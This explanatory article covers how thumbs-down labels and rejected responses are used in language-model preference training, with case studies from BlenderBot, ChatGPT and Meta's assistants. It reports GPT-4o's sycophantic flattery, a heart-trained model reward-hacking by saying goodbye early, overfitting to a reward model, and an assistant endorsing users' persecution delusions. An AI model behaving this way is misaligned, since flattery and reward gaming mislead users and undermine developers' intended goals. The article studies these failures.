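# Negative feedback in preference training: how thumbs-down labels and dispreferred responses shape language models

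## What is negative feedback in language-model training?

Negative feedback is any signal, from a person or a machine, that a language model's response to a prompt was bad or was worse than another response. Developers collect many of these signals and train the model on them, hoping it will produce fewer responses like those that received negative feedback.

Negative feedback enters late in a language model's training. In pretraining, the model learns to continue text from the web, so given a question about the capital of France, it may just continue with more questions about capitals, as Lambert notes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). Instruction tuning then trains it to answer questions by imitating good answers, without using rejected ones. Preference training adds rejected responses. It shows the model what a better response looks like and also, in Lambert's account,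 which types of response it should avoid.

### Probabilities over responses

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. Logits can be any number, positive or negative. A function called the softmax turns them into probabilities by raising the constant e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results.

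p(i) = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Here zᵢ is the logit of option i, and the sum runs over all the options. Suppose a user asks a model for the capital of Australia. The model chooses among four answers, with each whole answer counted as one option, and the user will reject "Sydney". Later sections use this example in their calculations.

| Response | Logit | exp(logit) | Probability | Log-probability |
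|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sydney | 2.30 | 10 | 0.50 | −0.69 |
| Canberra | 1.79 | 6 | 0.30 | −1.20 |
| Melbourne | 1.10 | 3 | 0.15 | −1.90 |
| "I don't know" | 0 | 1 | 0.05 | −3.00 |

The third column adds up to 20, and dividing each entry by 20 gives the probabilities, which therefore sum to one. When one answer, such as "Sydney", loses probability, the other three together gain the same amount. Only the differences between logits matter, since adding the same number to all four doesn't change the probabilities.

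The last column holds the natural logarithm of each probability. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before. Real responses run to hundreds of tokens, so this product gets tiny. A response of 100 tokens, each with probability 0.9, has a probability of about 0.00003. Logarithms turn the product into a sum, here about −10.5, which is much easier to work with. A log-probability of zero means certainty, and as a probability approaches zero, its logarithm falls without limit.

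Researchers call the model in training the policy, and mean by it this whole distribution over responses to each prompt.

### What a rejection looks like in a dataset

A user, an annotator or a program can reject "Sydney" in several ways, and each leaves a different record.

| Form of rejection | What the dataset holds |
|---|---|
| Thumbs-down | The prompt, "Sydney", and the label False |
| Losing place in a pair | The prompt, "Canberra" as chosen, "Sydney" as rejected |
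| Low rating | The prompt, "Sydney", and a number such as 1 out of 5 |
| Failed automatic check | Often just the prompt and the means of checking; the failure arises during training |
| AI judge's verdict | A label, choice or score as above, sometimes with the judge's critique |
| Written complaint | The prompt, the response or pair, and the text of the complaint |

The first two layouts follow Hugging Face's *Dataset formats and types*, the guide to a popular open-source training library. Companies keep more than these fields. When a user of Claude presses either thumb, Anthropic stores the entire related conversation for up to five years, and removes the link to the user's ID before using it. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, a 2025 paper, describes a variant at Meta, where users of the company's chatbot can give a response a "Love" reaction. Each training example holds up to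 ten turns of earlier conversation, the latest prompt, the response, and a 1 if the user gave the reaction or a 0 if not. Because a 0 covers both bad answers and good ones that users didn't mark, it is much weaker evidence of a bad response than a thumbs-down, though the two look alike in a file.

Comparisons also lose information when developers turn them into training data. Annotators often grade how strongly they prefer one response. Lambert describes five-point scales with a tie in the middle and an eight-point scale, from Anthropic's early work, that doesn't allow ties. Developers then commonly reduce the grade to a simple choice between the two responses before training. The response that wasn't chosen, called the dispreferred response, may be perfectly good, and the chosen one may be incorrect, because the annotator only had to prefer it to the other.

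Ratings judge one response at a time, but developers can turn them into pairs. One simple method, used for the UltraFeedback dataset, pairs the highest-rated response to a prompt with a randomly chosen lower-rated one. On the sample scale Lambert gives, a 4 out of 5 means correct, clear and useful, but a response with that rating can still be labeled "rejected" in training if another scored 5. Developers can also convert pairs into individually labeled responses, for example with a function in Hugging Face's *Data Utilities*. A response that narrowly lost a comparison then gets the same label as one that received a thumbs-down from an angry user.

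An automatic check compares an answer with a known solution or runs code against tests. Hugging Face specifies that datasets for GRPO, a widely used reinforcement-learning algorithm, consist of prompts. The model produces responses during training, and the checker marks them immediately. Developers can also save the results as pairs, with a correct answer labeled "chosen" and an incorrect one labeled "rejected". A finer format labels each step of a solution, which helps locate the mistake. In Hugging Face's example, the question is whether 9.8 or 9.11 is larger. The step that works out the two fractional parts is labeled True, and the conclusion that 9.11 is larger is labeled False.

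An AI judge is a second language model that does the annotator's work. Under one judging prompt in *Bootstrapping Exploration with Group-Level Natural Language Feedback in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the judge compares a model's response with a high-quality reference answer, then writes a critique of the response and gives a verdict, A or B. The judge must write the critique as if the response were the only answer, because the model that receives the critique will not see the reference.

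Written feedback can record why a response was judged worse. Each example in *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation* (2026) contains a prompt, two responses, a label for the better one, and a human's explanation of the choice in a sentence or two. The paper describes such explanations as the easiest text feedback to collect, since an annotator who compares two responses must already have worked out why one is better. Even so, they often cover only a minority of a dataset. *EnGRICH* (2026), for example, trains on 60,000 pairs, of which 12,000 have human critiques. A written critique can also add little to a label. *Critique-GRPO* (2025) tests one that says only "The generated solution is incorrect." A fuller version adds the right answer, 7/25.

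### From feedback to a changed model

Developers use these records to change a model in two main ways. In the older one, they first train a reward model, a separate network that learns from the feedback to give any response a numerical score. The language model then generates responses to a set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes the higher-rated responses more likely and the lower-rated ones less likely. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the company's own practice this way. InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model that set the pattern, used 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for the reinforcement learning.

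On this route, the user's rejection of "Sydney" affects the language model only indirectly, by changing the reward model, which then scores thousands of responses the user never saw. If responses can be checked automatically, developers can leave out the reward model and use the pass or fail result as the reward.

The other approach trains the policy directly on the labelled responses. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), introduced in May 2023, uses preference pairs and needs no separate reward model. Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO) uses single responses marked desirable or undesirable, so it can learn from a thumbs-down without pairing it with another response.

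The routes usually differ in whose responses the model learns from. In reinforcement learning, the responses are normally on-policy, meaning that the current model has just written them. A stored dataset may instead hold off-policy responses, written by an earlier version or a different model. Lambert uses the term more loosely for preference data, counting responses from the current family of models as on-policy, and considers such data particularly important for good results. This makes sense for rejected responses, because lowering the probability of something the model would hardly ever write corrects another model's mistake rather than its own.

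Many developers use both routes. Tülu 3, an open recipe from 2024, starts with about a million instruction examples, then uses about a million preference pairs, and finally applies reinforcement learning on roughly 10,000 prompts whose answers can be checked automatically. Some 2026 recipes, such as the one for NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra, give far more weight to reinforcement learning. Developers train a set of specialist models and then have one final model learn from all of them.

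With either method, developers usually keep a frozen copy of the model from before preference training, called the reference model. They use it to measure how much training has changed the probability of each response.

Reinforcement learning keeps the policy from drifting too far from its starting point, the reference model, by subtracting a penalty from the reward. The penalty is β times the KL divergence, which is the log-probability of a response under the policy minus its log-probability under the reference model, averaged over responses the policy generates. A larger β keeps the policy closer to the reference model but leaves it less room to increase the reward. DPO's loss includes the same constant.

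### Where the right answer could come from

Suppose a user asks for the capital of Australia, the model answers "Sydney", and the user presses thumbs-down. The dataset gains a row with the prompt, the response "Sydney" and the label False, but not the correct answer, Canberra. To produce correct answers, and not just make "Sydney" less likely, training on such rows also requires information about what the model should do. That information, here called positive content, could come from the label, the contrast between labelled responses, or the model's earlier training.

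A user who replies "No, it's Canberra" to a wrong answer supplies the right one, but most feedback doesn't. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes feedback that evaluates behaviour from feedback that instructs, by communicating a desired behaviour, and feedback that describes, for instance by stating a rule. Thumbs, ratings and comparisons, the main ways people give feedback to language models in training, all evaluate. They can mark an answer as bad but can't supply the correct one.

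Negative feedback can carry information through the contrast between rejected and preferred responses. If an annotator asked to compare answers about Australia's capital prefers "Canberra" to "Sydney", the dataset contains the correct answer even though the annotator explained nothing. The signal depends on which response "Sydney" is paired with. If the annotator preferred "I don't know", the pair favours admitting ignorance. If the only alternative was "Melbourne", a model cannot learn the capital from the pair, whichever answer the annotator prefers. The contrast can also span thousands of prompts, where approved answers that name the real capital and rejected ones that name the largest city could give a reward model a pattern that no single judgement contains.

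The probabilities must sum to one, so any probability that "Sydney" loses goes to the other answers. "Canberra" is already the most likely of those, so the user's click might be enough. If "Canberra" and "Melbourne" swapped probabilities, though, the next most likely answer after "Sydney" would also be wrong. Any help in finding the right answer would have come from what the model learned in pretraining, since the click only makes "Sydney" less likely.

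The distinction affects what feedback is worth paying for. Developers need written reasons if the label itself must describe a good response, and well-matched pairs if a contrast between two responses is enough. If the model can infer what a good response looks like, cheap thumbs-down labels can teach it a lot, but only on questions where it has already partly learned the answer.

Researchers disagree about how far that last possibility extends. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, use "negative learning" for any training that lowers the likelihood of selected outputs. They point out that its basic objective "specifies no learning target". The objective also has no natural stopping point, because a log-probability can fall without limit. Some of the work they review nevertheless finds that making a response less likely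 steers the model towards an implicit target, the alternatives it already favoured. Other work treats this as targeted forgetting, or as regularisation, which restrains the rest of the learning.

A simpler experiment, without training, gives some idea of how much a model's own knowledge can contribute. *Seq@K* (2026) gave models up to five attempts at a task, told them after each failure only that they had failed, and compared their success rates with those from five independent attempts. On two coding benchmarks, this feedback raised the success rate of Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 by 17 to 26 percentage points, because the model could work out why its code had failed. It changed the coding success rates of DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3 Coder Flash by at most 3.3 points. On another benchmark, where a rubric lists requirements that the models could not easily guess, the average gain across six models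 was one point.

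## What does a thumbs-down measure?

In August 2022, Meta put a chatbot called BlenderBot 3 on a public website for adults in the United States, who could mark any of its messages with a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down. The data are still useful because Meta released the conversations and paid crowdworkers to judge many of the same messages.

BlenderBot 3 gave users who pressed thumbs-down a menu of reasons: off topic or ignoring me, nonsensical or incorrect, rude or inappropriate, looks like spam or ads, and other (Shuster, Xu and colleagues, 2022). The bot then apologised and sometimes asked what it could have done better.

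Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, analysed the bot's first three and a half months of deployment, when it sent about 2.8 million messages. Users gave a thumbs-down to 2.2% of them and a thumbs-up to about as many. Only 31% of users ever pressed either button. Three crowdworkers also judged each message in a sample as good or bad, and the majority vote set the label.

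| What the user did | Messages | Share that crowdworkers called good |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-up | 51,338 | 89.7% |
| Nothing | 2,637,942 | 82.5% |
| Thumbs-down, "other" | 5,195 | 70.5% |
| Thumbs-down, "nonsensical" | 26,747 | 53.2% |
| Thumbs-down, "inappropriate" | 2,272 | 45.8% |
| Thumbs-down, "off topic" | 21,584 | 38.4% |

When the four reasons are weighted by how often users chose them, crowdworkers rated about 49% of the disliked messages good and 51% bad. They rated only 17.5% of unmarked messages bad, so a thumbs-down multiplied the odds that a message was bad by about five. A thumbs-up only cut those odds roughly in half, so Meta learned more from each thumbs-down than from each thumbs-up.

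The crowdworkers' judgments can also be wrong. In an earlier check on a smaller version of the bot, Shuster and colleagues found that crowdworkers agreed with 79% of users' dislikes, a much higher rate than in the later check. But the earlier check counted a message as disliked if even one of three crowdworkers disliked it, while the later one required two. The choice of voting rule can therefore change how reliable users' labels appear. Users also had an advantage over the crowdworkers because they knew what they wanted from the bot.

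### Who presses the button

Scaling the crowdworkers' verdicts up to the whole deployment gives roughly 495,000 bad messages. Users gave only about 6% of them a thumbs-down. They gave about 2% of the good messages a thumbs-up and about 1% a thumbs-down. The thumbs-down data therefore includes only a small share of the bad messages, and users chose which ones.

Later products have had similar or lower rates. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) studied a coding assistant called Cider Chat and found that 372 developers used the thumbs on about 200 of 36,000 turns, or 0.6%. In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026), readers of AI-written reviews of research papers voted on 690 of 27,587 comments, liking 407 and disliking 283. They also marked 41% of the comments they disliked as resolved, apparently often to dismiss a comment they disagreed with, so "resolved" could mean that a reader had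 either addressed a comment or rejected it.

For a company with hundreds of millions of users, the low number of clicks is a smaller problem than the difference between people who click and people who don't. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (2026) simulates this difference by giving each topic its own base rate of feedback, between 2% and 12%, and letting dissatisfaction multiply that rate by up to ten. Suppose that 625 of 1,000 responses satisfy their users, that satisfied users click 5% of the time, and that dissatisfied users click 25% of the time. The company receives about 31 thumbs-up and 94 thumbs-down. Even though every click is honest, the satisfaction rate calculated from them is 25% instead of the true 62.5%.

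This distortion would do less harm in training than in measurement if it were the same everywhere, because training depends mainly on which responses are worse. But it varies by topic. If people who ask for medical advice complain more readily than people who ask for poems, a model trained on the clicks can learn that medical answers are bad.

The button's design also affects what feedback it collects. Participants in *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (2026) readily used the thumbs when a response was unhelpful or irrelevant. For more serious problems, such as a potentially harmful response, some looked for another way to report them instead, especially if they thought the thumbs were only a vote. Some products have a separate form for legal complaints. Thumbs-down data may therefore be missing some of the worst responses.

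### Six reasons for the same click

A user who rejects an answer about Australia's capital may have any of several reasons.

| Cause | Example | Should the model give this response less often? |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer | "Sydney" | Yes |
| Unwelcome truth | "Canberra", to a user who is sure it's Sydney | No |
| Refusal | The model won't help find a stranger's home address | No, if the refusal was right |
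| Style | "Canberra", after four paragraphs of history | The fact should stay and the history should go |
| Mood | "Canberra", after ten minutes of useless answers | No |
| Mischief | "Canberra", to a user who marks good answers as bad for fun | No |

A thumbs-down is recorded the same way in a dataset whatever the user's reason for it. Letting users pick a reason from a menu helps only a little. Meta's menu put "nonsensical" and "incorrect" in one option and had no option for an answer that was true but unwelcome.

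Evidence about how users rate unwelcome truths is mostly indirect, because a user who rejects a true answer usually thinks it is false. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, studied conversations with Anthropic's Claude for signs that the assistant might distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. In some, the assistant endorsed elaborate stories of persecution, with words like "CONFIRMED". Severe cases of this kind appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. But conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm had higher thumbs-up rates than the baseline. If people give a thumbs-up to an assistant that agrees with a delusion, they probably also give a thumbs-down to one that doesn't. The study didn't test this directly, and people who rate conversations are a self-selected group.

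Refusals seem to cause fewer complaints than one might expect. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) studied users' replies to model responses in two large collections of chat logs. Refusals made up less than 3% of responses and were no more common among those that drew negative feedback. Their influence was easier to see in praise, which users tended to give when the model went along with improper requests. In one collection, many of the compliments came from people trying to talk the model out of its safety rules. The study covered written replies, and thumbs ratings may work differently.

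Mood is hard to separate from the other things a thumbs-down measures because the label attaches to one response but may reflect the whole conversation. A user who has received five bad answers may press thumbs-down on a sixth that is fine. When a user compares two responses to the same prompt, the effect of the earlier conversation cancels out because it is the same for both, but a lone thumbs-down still includes that effect.

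Xu and colleagues classed about a quarter of BlenderBot's conversations as adversarial, meaning that a safety filter flagged more than 5% of the messages. Yet people who insulted the bot often still used the feedback buttons sincerely. Crowdworkers rated 35.6% of the messages marked "off topic" in adversarial conversations as good, compared with 38.8% in ordinary ones. The gap was larger for messages marked "inappropriate" (50% in adversarial conversations and 44% in ordinary ones) and for those given a thumbs-up (80.9% and 91.7%).

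### Cleaning and using BlenderBot's feedback

Meta filtered users as well as individual clicks, on the theory that someone who gives one false label will give more. The researchers trained a model on part of the feedback and had it predict the rest, then rotated the parts until it had predicted every label. If a user's clicks differed from the predictions too often, they removed that user's feedback.

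Shuster and colleagues describe a benchmark in which half of the simulated users were trolls. Ordinary training produced an error rate of 31%. Removing suspicious examples one by one reduced it to 19%, and also considering each user's record reduced it to 12%. With no trolls, the same filter raised the error only slightly, from 4% to 5%.

Filtering helped much less on the real deployment. Xu and colleagues trained reward models to classify messages as good or bad, and tested them on messages where all three crowdworkers agreed. Training on the raw thumbs gave 80.7% accuracy, and filtering them raised it to 82.0%. Training on 22,928 crowdworker labels gave 88.8%, although there were four times as many user clicks. Using both sources gave 89.2%. Crowdworker labels had some advantage because other crowdworkers labeled the test messages, though the result also fits with trolls being a minor part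 of the noise. The filter can find people who click carelessly, but it can't do much about people who sincerely disagree.

Meta then trained the chatbot to imitate the responses labeled good. For those labeled bad, it used the Cringe loss, which makes the words of a rejected response less likely relative to other words the model might have chosen. Meta compared several sources of labels using a version of the chatbot with 3 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network.

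| Source of the labels | Responses the reward model called good | Word overlap with reference responses |
|---|---|---|
| None (original chatbot) | 83.3% | 16.52 |
| Users' own clicks | 85.1% | 15.22 |
| Reward model trained on users' clicks | 89.5% | 16.78 |
| Full reward model, good responses only | 90.3% | 16.64 |
| Full reward model, good and bad responses | 90.4% | 17.48 |

Using the clicks directly hardly helped, and it reduced the word overlap with responses from Meta's own experts. The clicks helped much more when they first went through a reward model, which could smooth out individual mistakes and label the 95% of messages that users had not rated. Adding the bad responses to the good ones barely changed the reward model's score but improved the overlap. The overlap is more trustworthy here because, in the last two rows, the reward model both supplied the labels and scored the results.

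In a separate safety experiment, negative examples worked poorly without good responses to replace them. When Meta added unsafe messages to a chatbot's training as negative examples, with no safe replacements, the share of responses that the reward model rated as good fell from 90.4% to 71.3%. The chatbot often became incoherent, and in the most hostile conversations only 64.8% of its responses were safe, up from 59.8%. Xu and colleagues suggest that it had too few examples of what to say about sensitive subjects. Training it to change the subject politely raised safety in those conversations to 99.4%, but it then did so too often. Adding the polite deflection as a negative example in harmless conversations brought the share of responses rated as good back to 90.4%, with safety at 99.6%. The negative examples were useful once the chatbot had a good response to sensitive subjects and only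 needed to learn when not to use it.

Meta then trained the full 175-billion-parameter model in three rounds, using labels from the reward model and a safety classifier, and later kept only labels with more than 80% confidence. Crowdworkers rated 85.3% of the original chatbot's responses as good. That figure rose to 88.7%, 90.9% and finally 94.4% for the new version, BlenderBot 3x. Ratings from the public also improved, with thumbs-up rising from 2.12% to 3.47% of messages and thumbs-down falling from 1.63% to 1.40%.

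The jump to 94.4% is good evidence that a company can improve a chatbot with feedback from its deployment, but weaker evidence that the thumbs-downs themselves helped, because the reward model had also learned from crowdworkers and safety datasets, and the final training included praise as well as rejections. The crowdworkers' test covered only conversations that Meta considered safe.

### GPT-4o and the reward for agreeing

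In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users. The update made the model noticeably sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI finished the release on 25 April, changed the model's system prompt late on the 27th to limit the damage, and began restoring the old version on the 28th.

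The update included a new reward signal built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI defended the idea in its longer account, writing that "a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong". In the BlenderBot data, that was true about half the time. OpenAI also wrote that user feedback can favour more agreeable responses, and that the update's changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Changes to the model's memory of users and the freshness of its data may also have contributed, though each change had looked beneficial by itself.

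OpenAI's tests missed the problem. Its standard evaluations looked good, but none of those used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. It also ran an A/B test, giving the new model to a small group of users and comparing their behaviour with that of other users. The group seemed to like the model. But thumbs ratings were one of the test's measures, and OpenAI had just trained the model to get better thumbs ratings, so a flaw in what they measure would have affected the training and the test in the same way. Some of the company's expert testers did report that the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the good results with users, and later called this the wrong decision.

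OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter statement from the days after the release, attributes the sycophancy to too much focus on "short-term feedback". It also says the company already used thumbs to shape its models, so it is unclear how the new reward differed from earlier practice. Neither account gives the weight of the thumbs signal, the number of clicks behind it, or a comparison between the update with and without it. They also don't separate thumbs-up from thumbs-down, so the model might have learned flattery because users rewarded it, or learned to stop disagreeing because users punished that. The incident shows that a model trained partly on thumbs became sycophantic, and OpenAI thinks the thumbs probably contributed, but how much is unknown outside the company.

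### Hearts, and silence as a rejection

For a related signal, Meta published many of the numbers that OpenAI left out. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* describes how the company trained its assistant, Meta AI, to earn more heart ("Love") reactions. The researchers first compared possible signals by how well they predicted whether users would still be using the assistant in their second week. When the share of hearts in a user's first-day feedback measure was 10 percentage points higher, the odds of staying were 8% higher. The same difference in thumbs-up went with 5% higher odds, and in thumbs-down with 7% lower odds, so thumbs-down predicted leaving about as well as hearts predicted staying. Meta chose hearts because they had the strongest positive link to staying, were plentiful in total and seemed easy to interpret.

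Only about 0.1% of messages received a heart. Meta built a set of a million examples in which it raised the share with hearts to 10%. The other 900,000 were all labeled 0, although most of the users who received them had probably expressed no opinion. If even one message in twenty deserved a heart, at least 98% of the deserving messages in the original traffic would have been labeled 0.

The reward model predicts hearts well. Across ten earlier versions of the assistant, its average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the actual change in the rate at which users gave hearts. But using the prediction as a reward causes problems. Good clarifying questions, correct refusals and useful steps in the middle of a task rarely get hearts, so the reward model learns to give them low scores. For each prompt, Meta's training generated four responses and favoured the one with the best score, so a response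 that users would have accepted without reacting could lose to one that they would have given a heart.

Meta combined this reward with separate ones for helpfulness and safety, and tested three versions on real users.

| Weight on hearts | Change in heart rate | Average helpfulness score | Unsafe responses on a safety test | Messages containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 1.53 | 11.4% | 0.72% |
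| 0.1 | +9.7% | 1.46 | 12.8% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 1.28 | 12.7% | 2.8% |

Only 0.1% of messages received a heart at baseline, so the 28% gain amounts to about 28 extra hearts per 100,000 messages. The increases were largest in role-play, relationship support and casual chat, and the most visible change was a more cheerful tone.

People often leave a heart at the end of a conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. As a result, the most heavily trained model began saying goodbye to users who hadn't finished, sometimes turn after turn. This is reward hacking, where a model scores well without doing what its developers wanted. Both heart-trained models also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original model.

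The reward model was poor at telling factual responses from false ones. A user who asks for the capital of Australia has little reason to leave a heart for "Canberra", but may well leave one for a warm and confident "Sydney". The reward model also penalised proper refusals. Filtering the training data barely changed this bias, so the team relied on the separate safety reward to counteract it.

These problems may not come from using single labels instead of comparisons. Meta tested single labels with an existing set of preference pairs from Anthropic. The researchers kept one response from each pair, labelled it good or bad, and trained a reward model on the result. It was only about 3% less accurate at choosing between two responses than a model trained on the full pairs, and the difference shrank with more data. However, the labels still came from annotators who had read and compared two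 responses, so the finding applies to single labels based on careful judgement.

### Why Meta stopped using user signals as a direct reward

Meta was more cautious in its work on AI characters for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of the model behind these characters. The team trained other models to predict five user signals: a heart, a thumbs-up, a thumbs-down, written feedback, and whether the user continued the conversation within ten minutes. They found four biases that made these predictive models unsuitable as a direct reward in reinforcement learning.

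- **Delayed feedback.** Users often ignored a helpful clarifying question and gave a thumbs-up to the final answer. The models learned to prefer long answers to questions.
- **Endings.** Thumbs-up tended to come at the end of a conversation, where thanks and flattery are common. Nie and colleagues connect this with the sycophancy in ChatGPT.
- **Different rates for different uses.** The balance of positive and negative labels varied greatly between, for instance, romantic role-play and image generation. A model could predict the label by recognising the activity, without judging the response.
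- **Earlier turns.** The models paid too much attention to how satisfied the user already seemed, and too little to the latest response.

The third is the selection problem from the medical advice example, and the last is the effect of mood, now built into a reward. All four can occur when users are honest, so filtering out trolls would not remove any of them.

The team had also seen training push too hard on a learned reward. Before each release, they measured how often their reward models scored the new version's responses higher than the old one's. Successful versions usually had a win rate of 50% to 65%. Version 12's was 70.7% on prompts from ordinary users, but only 43.7% on prompts from internal testers. When Meta released it, a measure of active users' engagement fell by 2.9%, after an 18.2% gain with the previous version. The share of messages with emojis had also risen sharply. Nie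 and colleagues concluded that the model had overfitted to the reward model, and set a win-rate ceiling of 65% for later versions.

Version 12 is only indirect evidence about thumbs ratings, because the project's main reward came from trained annotators who compared responses, and user signals were secondary. If carefully collected comparisons can fail like this, noisier signals probably fail sooner, and the team seems to have understood it that way.

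The team used the user signals only in rejection sampling, where a biased score does less harm. In this method, a model writes several responses to a prompt, a scoring system ranks them, and the developers train the model to imitate the best one if it is good enough. The user signals added an extra score to that ranking. A biased score can still put the wrong response first, but only among the handful that the model wrote anyway, and the model can't keep adjusting its behaviour to exploit the score as it can in reinforcement learning. Of the five signals, the team used only two, thumbs-up and continuing the conversation, because these performed most reliably. They tried a thumbs-down model but left it out. Responses that lose in the ranking never enter training, so nothing directly lowers their probability.

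### What users know that AI judges miss

Some research also seems to suggest that developers should ignore users and have a strong AI model judge the responses. Liu and colleagues had a stronger model rewrite responses from chat logs, using the complaints users had made about them. Training on the rewrites helped on a test of short questions but not on one with longer, more realistic tasks. They also had a reward model compare each rewrite with a new response that the stronger model wrote without seeing the complaint. In one of the chat log collections, the reward model scored the rewrite higher only 19% of the time.

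Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, argue that the judges are at fault. They took answers to 500 difficult prompts and had a model insert an error in each, in four different ways. In one case, the model changed an instruction to delete inactive users from a database into an instruction to delete all users. Another model then tried to improve the damaged answer, with or without feedback about the error.

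Feedback that explained the fix raised the success rate of Google's Gemini 3 Flash from 86.3% to 95.6%, and that of the much smaller Qwen3-8B from 42.7% to 77.9%. With real complaints from chat logs, the rate rose from 70% to 89% for Gemini and from 26% to 53% for Qwen.

The researchers then picked out the cases where only the version written with feedback had fixed the problem, and had a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, choose the better version or call a tie. On the real complaints, it chose the fixed answer in 34% of cases when Gemini 3 Flash had written the answers and 54% when Qwen3-8B had. Without the user's complaint, the judge often missed the error and tended to choose the version with better style. Judges did worst on problems that similar models couldn't fix without help.

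A result in the earlier study by Liu and colleagues supports this explanation. When their reward model's input included the user's complaint, the rewrite's success rate against the fresh response rose from 19% to 48%. The complaint contained information that the reward model hadn't extracted from the conversation.

These results fit the evidence of noise better than the two papers' titles suggest. Don-Yehiya and colleagues first removed complaints that wouldn't apply to other people, such as a request for a vegan version after the user had asked for a pasta recipe, which left only 47.9% of the complaints. So about half of the real feedback was unsuitable for training a model that serves everyone, even though the users were sincere. The figures for real complaints are also less certain than those for planted errors. A model judged whether each answer had fixed the problem, and its agreement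 with human checkers was 0.81 for planted errors but only 0.24 for real complaints, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Most of this feedback was also much richer than a thumbs-down. The closest equivalent in the study was a message saying only that the answer was wrong. It raised the success rate by 3.4 percentage points for Gemini 3 Flash and 10.3 for Qwen3-8B, about a third of the gain from a full explanation. As in *Seq@K*, the models read this message and tried again, with no training involved.

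This finding also complicates the cleaning of thumbs-down data. Meta's filter for BlenderBot removed users whose clicks often disagreed with a model's predictions. That is sensible if those users are trolls, but a specialist who keeps rejecting confident, well-written mistakes would also disagree with the model, so the filter could remove the most useful feedback.

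## How does a reward model score the losing response of a pair?

Most reward models learn from preference pairs rather than from single clicks like BlenderBot's. Annotators choose between responses without scoring them, so the scores come from a formula that links scores to choices.

### From a choice to a loss

The statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the formula in 1952, as a way to rank items from paired comparisons. It assumes that each item i has a hidden strength pᵢ, which is a positive number, and that i beats j with this probability:

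P(i beats j) = pᵢ / (pᵢ + pⱼ)

An item with three times the strength of its rival wins three times out of four. Neural networks can output negative numbers too, so researchers write each strength as pᵢ = exp(rᵢ) and let the network produce r, the score. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by exp(rᵢ) then gives

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rᵢ − rⱼ))) = σ(rᵢ − rⱼ)

The function σ, called the sigmoid, turns any number into a probability. It is the softmax for two options, with the scores as logits.

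Let r_w be the winning response's score and r_l the losing one's. Training should make the annotator's choice probable, so the loss for one pair is minus the logarithm of that probability:

L = −log σ(r_w − r_l)

The derivative of this loss is −(1 − σ(r_w − r_l)) with respect to the winner's score and the same number with a plus sign with respect to the loser's. To reduce the loss, training therefore pushes the winner's score up and the loser's down by equal amounts. The size of the push is the probability that the model assigned to the loser being preferred.

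| Winner's score minus loser's | Probability of the annotator's choice | Loss | Push on each score |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.12 | 2.13 | 0.88 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.007 | 0.007 |

Training pushes the losing response's score down less strongly as the gap between the two scores grows, but the push never reaches zero, and there is no set score at which it stops.

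As Lambert describes, a reward model usually computes a score from its internal representation of the last token, and the same parameters produce both scores. The scores therefore can't change independently, and a training step on one pair can raise both or lower both. If the step is small, the gap between them still widens.

### Scores without a zero

Suppose someone adds a constant c(x) to the score of every response to prompt x. The constant can be different for each prompt. For any pair,

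(r_w + c(x)) − (r_l + c(x)) = r_w − r_l

The loss depends only on this difference, so the loss and its gradient stay the same. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) point out in *Poolwise* that the change also preserves every ranking of responses to the same prompt. Benchmarks that test whether a reward model picks the better of two responses can't detect the change.

In one pair, a user asks for the capital of Australia, and the annotator prefers "Canberra" to "Canberra" followed by four paragraphs of history. In another, a user asks for the capital of Turkey, and the annotator prefers "Istanbul" to "Izmir", though both are wrong (the capital is Ankara). If the reward model scores the first pair 2 and 1 and the second −7 and −8, the gap is 1 in both, so each pair has a preference probability of 0.73, a loss of 0.31 and a push of 0.27. The loss would be the same if the model gave the good answers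 −7 and −8 and the wrong ones 2 and 1.

A comparison teaches the reward model that one response is worse than another, but not whether either is bad. Training can treat a correct but rambling answer the same as one that names the wrong city if each loses its comparison.

*When Distance Distracts* (Xie, Bai and colleagues, 2025) describes a common design in which the score is a weighted sum of the numbers in the network's representation, plus a constant. The constant appears in both responses' scores and cancels, so the loss never trains it. It is the only parameter that could shift all scores up or down together.

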